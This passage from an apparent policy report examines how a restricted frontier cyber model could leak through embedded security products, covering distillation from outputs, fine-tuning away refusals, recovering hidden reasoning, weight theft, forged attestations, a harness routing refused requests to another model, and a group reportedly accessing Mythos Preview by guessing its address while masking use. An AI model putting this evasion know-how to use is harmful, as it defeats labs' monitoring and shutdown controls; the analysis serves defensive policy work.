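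It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic supplied the counts for Claude, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, treats them as unverified allegations. SCSP also warns that a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show that distillation caused it, because Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both of these sources came out months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The list may refer to later updates of R1 and V3, or it may be wrong.

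White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also argued that the distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). After Anthropic's first accusations, Fortune (2026) noted disagreement about where illicit copying ends and normal industry practice begins.

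The advisory's most important detail for embedded deployment may be that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added classifiers, so copiers can learn from much of Mythos's general ability without using a security product. The classifiers block its answers about security, but it is unclear how much security skill copiers can learn from its other answers.

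### Learning a dangerous skill from harmless answers

In chemistry, quite a lot of a model's skill can be copied from its outputs. For *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 questions about making harmless chemicals. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on those answers and tested it on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

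They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

gap recovered = (trained model − original open model) / (Claude − original open model)

After training on Claude's answers, Llama, an open model, recovered 38.8% of the gap between its original score and Claude's. Training on textbooks or on Llama's own answers gave little or no improvement, so Claude's answers added something that public material did not. With answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, Llama recovered 71.1% of the same gap.

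Another AI model assigned these scores. It agreed with human experts on 88% of comparisons but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted in answers, so the scores are approximate.

Harmless answers helped the copier much more when their subject was closer to the dangerous one. In one comparison, training on answers about making harmless organic chemicals recovered 33.7% of the gap, while training on answers about inorganic chemistry recovered 11.2%. Training on harmful answers recovered 50.9%, so blocking them cut the benefit to the copier by about a third.

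The study didn't test cybersecurity, but a security product's artifacts are probably much more closely related to attack skills than harmless chemistry is to weapons, because exploiting a flaw starts with finding it. Fable's answers to ordinary programming questions are less closely related to attack skills, though they still teach a model how software works.

### What a copier can learn from artifacts

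*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to copying a code scanner. It describes training a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics processor, to find vulnerabilities. Two larger open-weight models served as teachers, analysing each of about 13,000 code samples up to eight times. Roughly half the samples were flawed. The researchers kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer and trained the small model on it. The small model outperformed both teachers, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the task. As part of an agent, it found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects.

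A customer who tried this with a scanner's findings would lack three things that Nie and colleagues had:

- The teachers' reasoning. A version of the small model trained only on answers did worse, especially on kinds of flaws that were missing from its training data.
- Tool calls. Nie and colleagues also trained their model on records of o3 looking up functions while it searched whole projects. A scanner's customer sees the result of such a search but not the steps.
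- A free choice of questions. A copier with direct access can ask for 1,000 variations on a difficult case. A scanner's customer can choose the code, but the harness chooses the question.

The product's outputs give the customer examples that could be used to train another model. Each finding identifies a flaw, explains it and supplies a fix, which the customer can test. When the customer's programmers accept or reject a patch, they label the example without extra work. The functions that the scanner passed over can serve as examples of safe code, although some will contain flaws that it missed.

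A copier could also use the product's findings for reinforcement learning, by giving a model the flawed code and rewarding it for finding the flaw. The model works out its own reasoning, so the copier doesn't need the teacher's, but this method is harder to get right. When Nie and colleagues tried it, their model learned to call code safe too often because the reward penalized false alarms more than missed flaws.

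Many examples of flaws and fixes are already public. Nie and colleagues built the training set for VulnLLM-R from six public datasets, after removing many examples with wrong labels or too little context. Someone who copies a security product's outputs gains only what those datasets lack, such as new flaws and clear explanations. Defenders will publish some of that too. Project Glasswing's partners found more vulnerabilities than there are flawed samples in VulnLLM-R's training set, which has roughly 6,400. As maintainers release the fixes, anyone can collect them without buying a security product.

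Some products reveal more of the model's skill than others. A Cisco customer who records Mythos's attacks on their own application would also have the application's replies that led to each attack. Those records are close to what a distiller with direct access would collect, but only for attacking AI applications. Tenable's attack paths are probably less useful for distillation, because each describes a single network.

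### How long would it take to collect enough?

By a rough estimate, an ordinary customer could collect 500 findings a year, or 750,000 tokens, to train a copy on. This assumes 50 scans a year, 10 findings per scan, and 1,500 tokens for each finding with its explanation and patch. Ten findings is more than the three new flaws per project that Nie and colleagues' agent found, because Mythos is much stronger and most companies' code has had less scrutiny than popular open-source software.

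A hypothetical heavy user who deliberately scans flawed code, running 1,000 scans a year with 20 findings each, would collect 20,000 findings a year, or 30 million tokens. The table shows how long each customer would need to match the datasets and campaigns described above.

| Amount to match | Examples | Ordinary customer | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point where some of the chemistry tasks stopped improving | 500 | 1 year | 9 days |
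| Main dataset in the chemistry study | 5,000 | 10 years | 3 months |
| Flawed samples used to train VulnLLM-R | 6,400 | 13 years | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's reported campaign | 150,000 | 300 years | 7.5 years |
| MiniMax's reported campaign | 13 million | 26,000 years | 650 years |
| Alibaba's reported campaign | 28.8 million | 57,600 years | 1,440 years |

A scanner finding isn't equivalent to an exchange with a chatbot, and the assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of five. Even so, nobody could realistically copy Mythos's general ability from one scanner account. But a determined customer might gather enough examples in a few months to copy a narrow skill.

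The findings would also cost more than chatbot answers. If each scan read 5 million tokens (another assumption) at $8 per million, it would cost $40, or $2 per finding for the heavy user. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) bought 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, for $173, or less than two cents each. But $2 is not a high price for a company that wants its own flaw finder. At that rate, the $50,000 in credits that Anthropic offers some organisations over two months would pay for 25,000 findings.

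### Limits on accounts and usage

Limiting each account's usage does little against a copier with thousands of accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send.

Security products have an advantage here because a vendor with a few hundred business customers can check each one. Creating 25,000 fake companies that all buy a code scanner would be much harder than creating 25,000 chatbot accounts. But the copier might not need many accounts. In the example above, a single heavy user was enough, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that someone copying through an API can use their whole query budget on one valuable skill.

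To find copiers who spread their work over many accounts, Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repeated prompts on one narrow subject. Repeated prompts are a much less useful sign in an embedded product, because the harness sends almost the same prompt for every customer and every request is about the same subject. The vendor would have to watch which code customers submit. A company that scans 1,000 unrelated projects a year, or old versions of programs with well-known flaws, probably isn't protecting its own software.

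The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing intelligence between labs, cloud providers and resellers. Sharing intelligence could expose someone who splits the copying between several scanners that all run on the same model.

None of these checks would catch someone copying the model with data obtained from honest users. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying third parties' conversations as harder to stop than direct attacks. Companies have a stronger reason to protect security findings than chatbot conversations, because an attacker could use a finding to break in until the flaw is fixed. After that, companies may guard the record less carefully.

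### Withholding the reasoning

Most labs already hide their models' full reasoning from API users, partly to make distillation harder. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how well this works by training one open-weight model on another's answers to 10,000 prompts. The trained model solved 67.8% of a set of mathematics problems when those answers included the reasoning, and 31.4% when they didn't. Removing the reasoning did not lower its score on writing code, probably because a program already contains most of the thinking that went into it.

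A scanner's output falls between programming and mathematics. Writing a patch is programming, so hiding the model's reasoning may not prevent that skill from being copied. Finding the flaw takes several steps of deduction, as a mathematics problem does, and Nie and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the reasoning would make a copy worse at it.

Copiers can try to rebuild what the lab withholds. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, according to Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to invent plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, a short summary. They then used the invented reasoning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With DeepSeek's R1 as the target and a much weaker model supplying the practice examples, Qwen's scores changed as follows:

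| What Qwen learned from | Mathematics | Mixed science problems | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Answers with invented reasoning | 66.4% | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| Answers and summaries with invented reasoning | 71.8% | 36.3% | 30.9% |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse. Adding invented reasoning reversed most of that decline, but Qwen clearly improved on its original performance only when the researchers also had summaries, and then mainly in science. Using a stronger helper model and more queries improved the results. The small effect on coding suggests that the method would need changes before it could copy a code scanner.

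The summaries matter most for vendors. A product that returns only a patch resembles the "answers only" case, but a Claude Security finding includes a written explanation of the attack, which gives a copier something much more like a summary of the reasoning.

Confining a model to a product prevents one kind of leak. Some APIs send users the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, and Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered it as readable text. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) covers a related flaw at OpenAI. A product's customers don't receive the encrypted reasoning, though the vendor may.

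### Spoiling or marking the outputs

Labs can also alter a model's outputs to make them harder to learn from. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite another model's reasoning so that it stayed correct but was much less useful for training. This works only if whoever is copying the model trains on its reasoning. Customers never see the reasoning in an embedded product, so the vendor would have to alter the patch or the explanation instead.

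In Jiang's tests, altering the model's answers did little to prevent copying. Paraphrasing them had almost no effect on the copy. Replacing 30% of them with wrong answers made the copy slightly worse at conversation, but its coding score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. The tests used two models from the same family. The copier made no attempt to filter out bad data, so a more careful one would probably do even better.

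A security vendor could hardly prevent copying by giving wrong answers, because a faulty patch could leave an honest customer open to attack. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing only the style of the text, but acknowledges that any change to the final output risks making it less natural. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering responses only for suspected copiers. In a scanner, that would give worse security advice to a customer who might be innocent, so closing the account or delaying the results would be safer.

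Watermarks are hidden patterns that a lab can look for in a suspected copy. Ma and colleagues found that their watermarks survived training and that the test for them gave almost no false alarms. A watermark can help a lab prove copying but doesn't prevent it. It also requires text that can be worded in more than one way. A three-line patch may have only a few correct forms, and a severity rating has no room for a hidden pattern, so a vendor would probably have to put the watermark in the written explanations. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether watermarks would survive a copier who rebuilds the reasoning first.

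### The vendor can copy far more than its customers

Most of these limits on copying don't apply to the vendor. It sees the model's full replies and can record every tool call, because its own harness carries them out. Nie and colleagues trained their model on this kind of record of o3's searches. Even if the lab hides the reasoning, the vendor can see which files the model opened, in what order, and what it concluded.

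The vendor also sees every customer's results. With 500 ordinary customers, under the assumptions above, it would collect 250,000 findings a year without sending any unusual requests. That is more than the number of exchanges in DeepSeek's reported campaign. Security products normally keep records, so the lab would have trouble telling whether a vendor stores them to fix bugs or to train a model. An employee could also take the records without the vendor's knowledge.

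Vendors have good commercial reasons to want their own models. A small model is cheaper and faster, which matters most in endpoint detection. A vendor with its own model would also not depend on a lab that can change its prices or withdraw access.

Specialised models can already compete with general ones on some security tasks. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised model that runs on a single graphics processor with six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The specialised model wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe code, while the general models flagged between 10% and 50%. The test did not include Mythos, and a low false-alarm rate doesn't mean a model can find the hardest flaws.

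The lab's main protection is that it knows who the vendor is. A company with a public business has more to lose from a lawsuit or a cancelled contract than an anonymous buyer using a proxy service does. But if a vendor did train a copy, the lab could not monitor it or shut it off, because the vendor would have the copy's weights.

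## What changes when the vendor or the customer holds the weights?

A lab that handed over its own weights would also lose its filters, its logs and its ability to cut off access. Anthropic keeps Mythos on servers that it or a cloud company runs. But security vendors have good reasons to want models on their own machines, or even on their customers' laptops, and some now train their own models.

### Who controls the model in each place

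The table compares four places where a security product's model could run. It describes what each party could do technically, whatever its contract allows.

| Where the model runs | Who could copy the weights | Who could retrain it to stop refusing | Who can see the logs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's servers | The lab | The lab | The lab, and the vendor for its own traffic | The lab |
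| A cloud host, such as AWS GovCloud | The lab, and the host if it got around its own safeguards | The same parties | The host and the vendor, and the lab if the host shares them | The host, on its own decision or at the lab's request |
| The vendor's data centre | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| The customer's site or endpoint | The customer, and anyone who takes over the machine | The same parties | The customer, and the vendor if the product reports back | The customer, and the vendor while the machine stays connected |

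Retraining a model to stop refusing is cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one graphics processor and less than $200 per model. A thief might not even need to retrain a specialised cyber model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which already refuses very little.

The cloud host is the hardest case to classify. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock runs each lab's models in accounts that the lab cannot enter. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available on Bedrock on 30 November 2026, in the GovCloud region that AWS runs for US government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), only approved security teams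 have access, and GovCloud is the first region where they can use Mythos on data covered by US arms-export rules.

AWS claims that while a model is running in GovCloud, nobody, including AWS staff and the lab, can reach its weights, prompts or replies. AWS relies on specialised hardware that checks which software is running. The claim doesn't cover what happens to prompts afterwards. Under its *Data retention* rules, AWS keeps prompts and replies for the Fable models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. Anthropic's 30-day rule for Mythos also applies on cloud platforms.

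AWS no longer passes those records to Anthropic. In June, customers had to agree to send Anthropic their prompts before they could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called this a deal breaker, and another who could not legally share health data without a separate agreement with Anthropic. AWS has since taken over the review. This keeps customers' data in one place, but Anthropic now depends on AWS to notice misuse of a product that runs through Bedrock.

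Anthropic itself runs a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, and processes its data outside AWS's boundary, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* explains. A customer who knows only that a product "runs on AWS" can't tell which company monitors it for abuse.

### Taking a model back

The June shutdown is the best evidence that a lab can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could also withdraw the model when another company hosted it. InfoQ reports that Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all Bedrock users.

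Anthropic could also restore access selectively. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let the company return Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, while everyone else still lacked access. Nobody can control access to downloaded weights this way, because people who have them can ignore an order to delete them.

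Shutting off a hosted model takes it away from defenders at the same moment as any abusers. A hospital whose security product depended on the model could lose part of its protection in an evening, for reasons unrelated to the hospital. A vendor could reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready.

Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon involves a cloud deployment that the vendor cannot switch off remotely. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive as replying that the company has no "remote 'kill switch'" and cannot log in to the military's systems. Anthropic also can't see the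 prompts, and it can update the model only if both the government and its cloud provider agree.

Anthropic repeated the point to an appeals court in April (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026; Newsday, 2026). It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's own filings described work with cloud companies to stop Anthropic from making changes on its own, which suggests that the government wanted the same separation. By a hearing in July, the argument had moved to updates. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that the government worried that each new version, which someone has to install, could carry an undisclosed restriction.

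Amazon reportedly helped run both the Bedrock models that disappeared in June and the Pentagon's Claude. The two cases differed in who controlled the servers and whose instructions that operator would follow. If a lab put a cyber model on an isolated government network under the Pentagon's terms, it could not detect or stop misuse, even if it never let the customer download the weights.

### Why security products pull towards local models

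Speed matters more in security than in most uses of AI. NVIDIA (2026) cites a CrowdStrike figure of 27 seconds for the fastest breakout, the time a criminal takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. A cloud model that answers in two seconds could still help against an attack that fast. But it would be too slow to approve every program before it starts, because users would notice the delay. It also couldn't help if the attacker had cut the network connection.

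Military systems, power plants and some factories keep machines off the internet so that attackers can't reach them. Those machines can't reach a hosted model either, so there is no connection for its provider to cut. In October 2025 CrowdStrike backed an NVIDIA design for running security agents on government customers' own premises.

Security data is also unusually sensitive. It includes file names, login records and lists of unfixed flaws. Running the model locally avoids sending this data to a lab, which would give attackers one more place to steal it from.

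CrowdStrike (2026) claims that its own models cost 99% less than leading frontier models for detection and remediation. A saving of that size would cut the estimated cost of reading a million endpoint events from the $4,000 a day given earlier for Mythos to about $40. The claim comes from the company's own tests, but even a 90% saving would make more continuous monitoring affordable.

### What an endpoint can run in 2026

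A model's weights have to fit in memory. With weights stored at four bits each, a common compression for small devices, a model needs half a byte per parameter:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × 0.5

The model also needs room for the text it is working on, and the computer still has to run everything else.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Smallest realistic home |
|---|---|---|---|
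| A typical small on-device model | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | Recent office laptop |
| VulnLLM-R, the flaw finder described earlier | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | Laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One large data-centre processor |
| A hypothetical frontier model | 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | Server with many such processors |

Labs don't publish the size of their leading models, so the last row is only an illustration. Even if the true figure were ten times smaller, the weights would need 100 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary office laptop has.

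CrowdStrike already ships a small language model to endpoints. *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that the model arrived in version 8.10 of the company's sensor and runs on the NPU, a processor for AI work found in newer PCs. Montenegro describes a design in which small models on the device handle tasks that need privacy, speed or low cost, and large models in the cloud do the deeper analysis. A vendor could keep a dangerous model in the cloud and still get most of the speed of running models on the device.

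This division depends on small models staying harmless, which may not last. Exploiting a flaw takes much more than recognising it, but a vendor that put a model as good at finding flaws as VulnLLM-R on every endpoint would give a copy to every customer and to every intruder who reached a customer's machine.

### What happened to models already on devices

The antivirus company Cylance sold a product that used machine learning to score files as safe or malicious, with the model running on customers' computers. In 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, an analysis of the product. By studying it, the researchers learned which features led the model to score a file as safe, and found one general way to make malware pass. This method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

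BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. It fixed its cloud scoring and promised an update for endpoints within days. The sample was small, and the model was much simpler than a language model. Still, Skylight's result is more worrying than an ordinary missed detection, because a malware author could reuse the same bypass for almost any malware.

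A hosted detector can have the same kind of blind spot, but an attacker with a local copy can search for it without submitting files that the vendor might notice. The attacker can also keep the old copy after an update and may still be able to use it to find what the next version is likely to miss.

Many companies protect local models badly. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2021) examined 46,753 popular phone apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of those, 41% left their models unprotected, so anyone with the app could take them. Among the protected apps, the researchers extracted models from 66% with fairly simple techniques. If that rate held for all the protected apps, models could be extracted from about 80% of the 1,468.

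The models in the phone study did jobs such as recognising faces, reading bank cards and detecting malware. A lab would guard a frontier cyber model far more carefully than an app maker guards a model that reads bank cards. But the study found a weakness that better encryption alone doesn't remove. The device must decrypt the model to use it, and the person trying to copy the model owns the device.

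### How strong a thief does the lab have to stop?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money they can commit.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One | Days | Up to $1,000 |
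| 2 | Professional hacker with no special interest in the target | One | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal group, industrial spy or insider | About 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking group on a standard operation | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that labs could not yet withstand attacks at the fifth level and would probably need help from national security agencies. It advised labs to keep weights on a small number of closely watched systems. Shipping weights to customers spreads them across more systems that are less closely watched.

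Suppose a vendor installs a model at 500 sites, and each site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one site loses them that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the risk per site is only 0.1%, the chance is still about 39%. One theft would be enough to undo the restriction on access, because the thief could pass copies to anyone. Hospitals, schools and small banks are likely to be much easier targets than a lab.

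The scale needs updating for AI because RAND set its budgets before attackers could buy so much skill from a model. In Epoch's October test, each working Firefox exploit cost about $1,000 to produce, which is RAND's budget limit for an amateur, although Epoch had spent far more on preparation. Attackers at the lower levels can probably now do some of what RAND expected only from the level above.

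The size of a frontier model helps defenders as long as the weights stay in a few places. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives the lab time to notice. A dishonest customer with the same file on its own server could remove the disks and take them away.

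### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way across a network. Confidential computing extends the protection to the moment of use, by having the processor keep a region of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. A lab could use it to put a model in someone else's building:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
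2. The customer's server starts the model's software in the protected region. The processor signs a statement of which hardware and software it is running, a step that engineers call attestation.
3. The lab checks the signature, and sends the decryption key only if the software is a version it approved.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected region and runs the model there.

The approved software could include the harness, the filters and the logging, so a customer who removed any of them would fail the check and get no key. The lab could also regain the ability to switch the model off by issuing keys that expire after a day. On an isolated network, someone would have to carry in each new key by hand, so the customer would want keys that lasted for months, and the lab couldn't switch the model off until the current key expired.

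Labs will consider this kind of arrangement for general models. In 2025, Google began offering Gemini for customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection, on NVIDIA hardware that supports confidential computing.

The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected regions of recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted keys that let them forge attestations. The forged attestations also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI processors, because a remote party could no longer be sure that the protection was on. Intel and AMD do not claim that their designs stop this kind of attack.

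Excluding physical attacks is reasonable in a guarded cloud data centre, where an attacker would have to get past Amazon's staff to touch a machine. It is a serious problem at a customer's site if the customer is the suspected thief, because the customer can open the server in private. Confidential computing therefore works best where the lab already trusts whoever runs the building. It can keep an administrator or a remote intruder from reading the weights, but a state or a rich criminal group that bought the product could take its time attacking the hardware.

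It also does not prevent some kinds of misuse. A customer could still submit stolen code or collect outputs to train a copy, and a bug in the approved software could leak the weights even if every check passed.

### Vendors that own their models: CrowdStrike's SafeMind

A vendor can avoid most of this negotiation by starting from an open-weight model, as CrowdStrike did with SafeMind, launched on 1 September 2026. SafeMind combines an offensive model, Red Tempest, which looks for ways to attack, with a defensive model, Blue Solano, which develops protections. Their harnesses run the two against each other in a loop, and each successful attack is used to develop a new detection rule.

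CrowdStrike says both models are based on NVIDIA's Nemotron family, whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA gives details only for the defensive side, where Blue Solano builds on Nemotron 3 Super and a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, directs the harness. CrowdStrike trained the models further on data from its sensors, its intelligence about attackers and 15 years of responding to break-ins. A new unit, the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, does this work, and CrowdStrike appointed Bartley Richardson, formerly of NVIDIA, to lead it (CrowdStrike, 2026).

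NVIDIA says a closed frontier model can't be trained on private threat data without sending that data to an outside provider. CrowdStrike trains and runs its models on computers in CoreWeave's cloud, so the weights sit in a rented data centre, but CrowdStrike still controls them. Its chief AI officer describes it as the only company that "owns the entire stack, from sensor to harness to model."

The system attacks a replica of a network instead of the real one. NVIDIA and CrowdStrike built a simulation of NVIDIA's own infrastructure, where Red Tempest's agents scout, break in and take over machines while the defensive agents watch through CrowdStrike's sensors. In CRN's *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* (2026), Chris Ebley of Blackwood, a CrowdStrike reseller, says this avoids the risk of using live systems to prove that an attack works. It also limits misuse, since an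 offensive model that can reach only a simulation can't break into anything else. But a detailed replica would still show a dishonest user how to attack the network it copies.

CrowdStrike runs SafeMind inside Falcon and, according to Montenegro, holds the models back from broad release because of safety concerns. Vetted partners can get the models and harnesses separately through a programme called Project QuiltWorks. The launch announcement doesn't specify whether those partners will reach the models over a network or receive the weights. CrowdStrike can log and end partners' use over a network, but it can't recall an offensive model once a partner has the weights.

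CrowdStrike is both lab and vendor here, so no outside lab oversees how it uses the model. Anthropic can withdraw Mythos from a vendor that breaks its rules, but NVIDIA cannot do the same with Nemotron because it gave the weights away. Making the base model does not give NVIDIA access to SafeMind's logs, and NVIDIA could not switch SafeMind off if CrowdStrike gave Red Tempest to the wrong customer. CrowdStrike has to find its own mistakes or wait for a partner, a victim or a government to report them.

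CrowdStrike has reasons to be careful. It knows more about attackers than most labs do, and a break-in carried out with Red Tempest would badly damage a company that sells protection. But it also has a financial reason to widen access. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told CRN that having its own models is a "much broader monetization opportunity", because the company then earns money from the model's use as well as from the software around it. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same conflict, but when they supply a model to a vendor, two companies have to approve the product instead of one.

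Vendor-owned models can also weaken a lab's control over its own models. SafeMind's harnesses work with frontier and open models as well as CrowdStrike's, and Kurtz says the company will keep working with Anthropic and OpenAI. A harness like this could send each task to whichever model is cheapest or least likely to refuse. If OpenAI's model refused a request, the harness could pass it to Red Tempest, and OpenAI's logs would show only the refusal. If OpenAI cut CrowdStrike off, the product could switch to another model.

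How much danger this adds depends on how good the vendors' models are. CrowdStrike reports a 29% higher detection rate than leading frontier models and open-source baselines, but detection is a defensive skill, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Red Tempest can find and exploit unknown flaws as Mythos does. If it can't, the models with the most dangerous skill remain on servers that the labs and their cloud hosts control. Montenegro notes that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and others are also building security models, some of them open-weight. If those models become good enough, a shrinking share of the market will need a lab's approval.

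## What can insiders and intruders at the vendor do?

Embedded deployment stops customers from prompting the model directly, but the vendor's engineers, consultants and contractors still can. Any of them could use that access for an attack of their own, sell it, or have their login stolen by an intruder.

### Who at the vendor needs direct access?

Several jobs bring people into contact with the model, though few of them require unlimited access.

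| Role | Why the job involves the model | What would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harness developer | Writes the model's instructions and studies its replies | The model running on sample code |
| Tester | Tries to push the model outside its task | A sandbox with no customer data and no internet |
| On-call engineer | Finds out why a scan failed | Error records and the raw replies from that one scan |
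| Support staff | Explains a finding to a customer | The artifact |
| Consultant in a managed service | Directs the model at a client's systems | Access for one client, until the contract ends |

Testers are the hardest to supervise. Their job is to ask for things the product should refuse, so a log full of exploit requests looks normal for them.

A managed service needs more people than a product. A team of 20 might build and maintain a scanner for 500 customers. Serving those customers through a managed service would take another 125 consultants if each could handle four clients at once. Many of those consultants would also hold logins to their clients' systems, so a dishonest one would have both a skilled model and access to the systems. Anthropic opened managed services to new applicants before products, and so chose the option that requires trusting more people.

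An insider may not need to send the model any unusual requests. Suppose an engineer at a scanner company creates a fake customer account and connects a copy of a popular open-source web server. The harness scans it as usual, so the lab sees an ordinary scan among thousands. The engineer then reads the model's raw replies, including any exploit code that the product would have filtered out.

The engineer could also switch off the output filter for one account, or make the scanner leave out a finding about a company they plan to attack. They might not need the model, because the vendor's database already lists unfixed flaws in its customers' software.

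### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview on launch day

A small group of unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, on 21 April, based on one unnamed person and documents. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

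Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes a longer extract from Bloomberg's report, which explains how the group got access. Its members met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where they hunted for news of unreleased models and used bots to search websites such as GitHub for details that companies had left exposed. Bloomberg's source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and that work gave the source permission to use some of the company's models and testing software.

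The group still had to find Mythos, and guessed its online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. They knew that format from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. The source said the group could also access several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Members used Mythos regularly but, according to the source, never for cybersecurity. They gave it harmless tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Two days after Bloomberg's story, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access.

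Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond that environment. It did not confirm the reported details about the guessed address, the length of the access or the other models. Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models.

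Anthropic's long August account of its security work, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), does not mention the case. The details of how the group got in still rest on Bloomberg's source and the evidence the group supplied.

If Bloomberg's report is right, the main failure was that a contractor's account could open a model the contractor had no need to use, and the only barrier was an address that outsiders could guess. Anthropic could have prevented this by restricting each account to a list of permitted models.

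The case is strong evidence that restricted access can fail quickly, but weak evidence of harm, since the only available report describes curious people making websites. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The contractor was testing models rather than building a security product, but a vendor's developers would need a similar kind of account.

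### Security professionals who turned to crime

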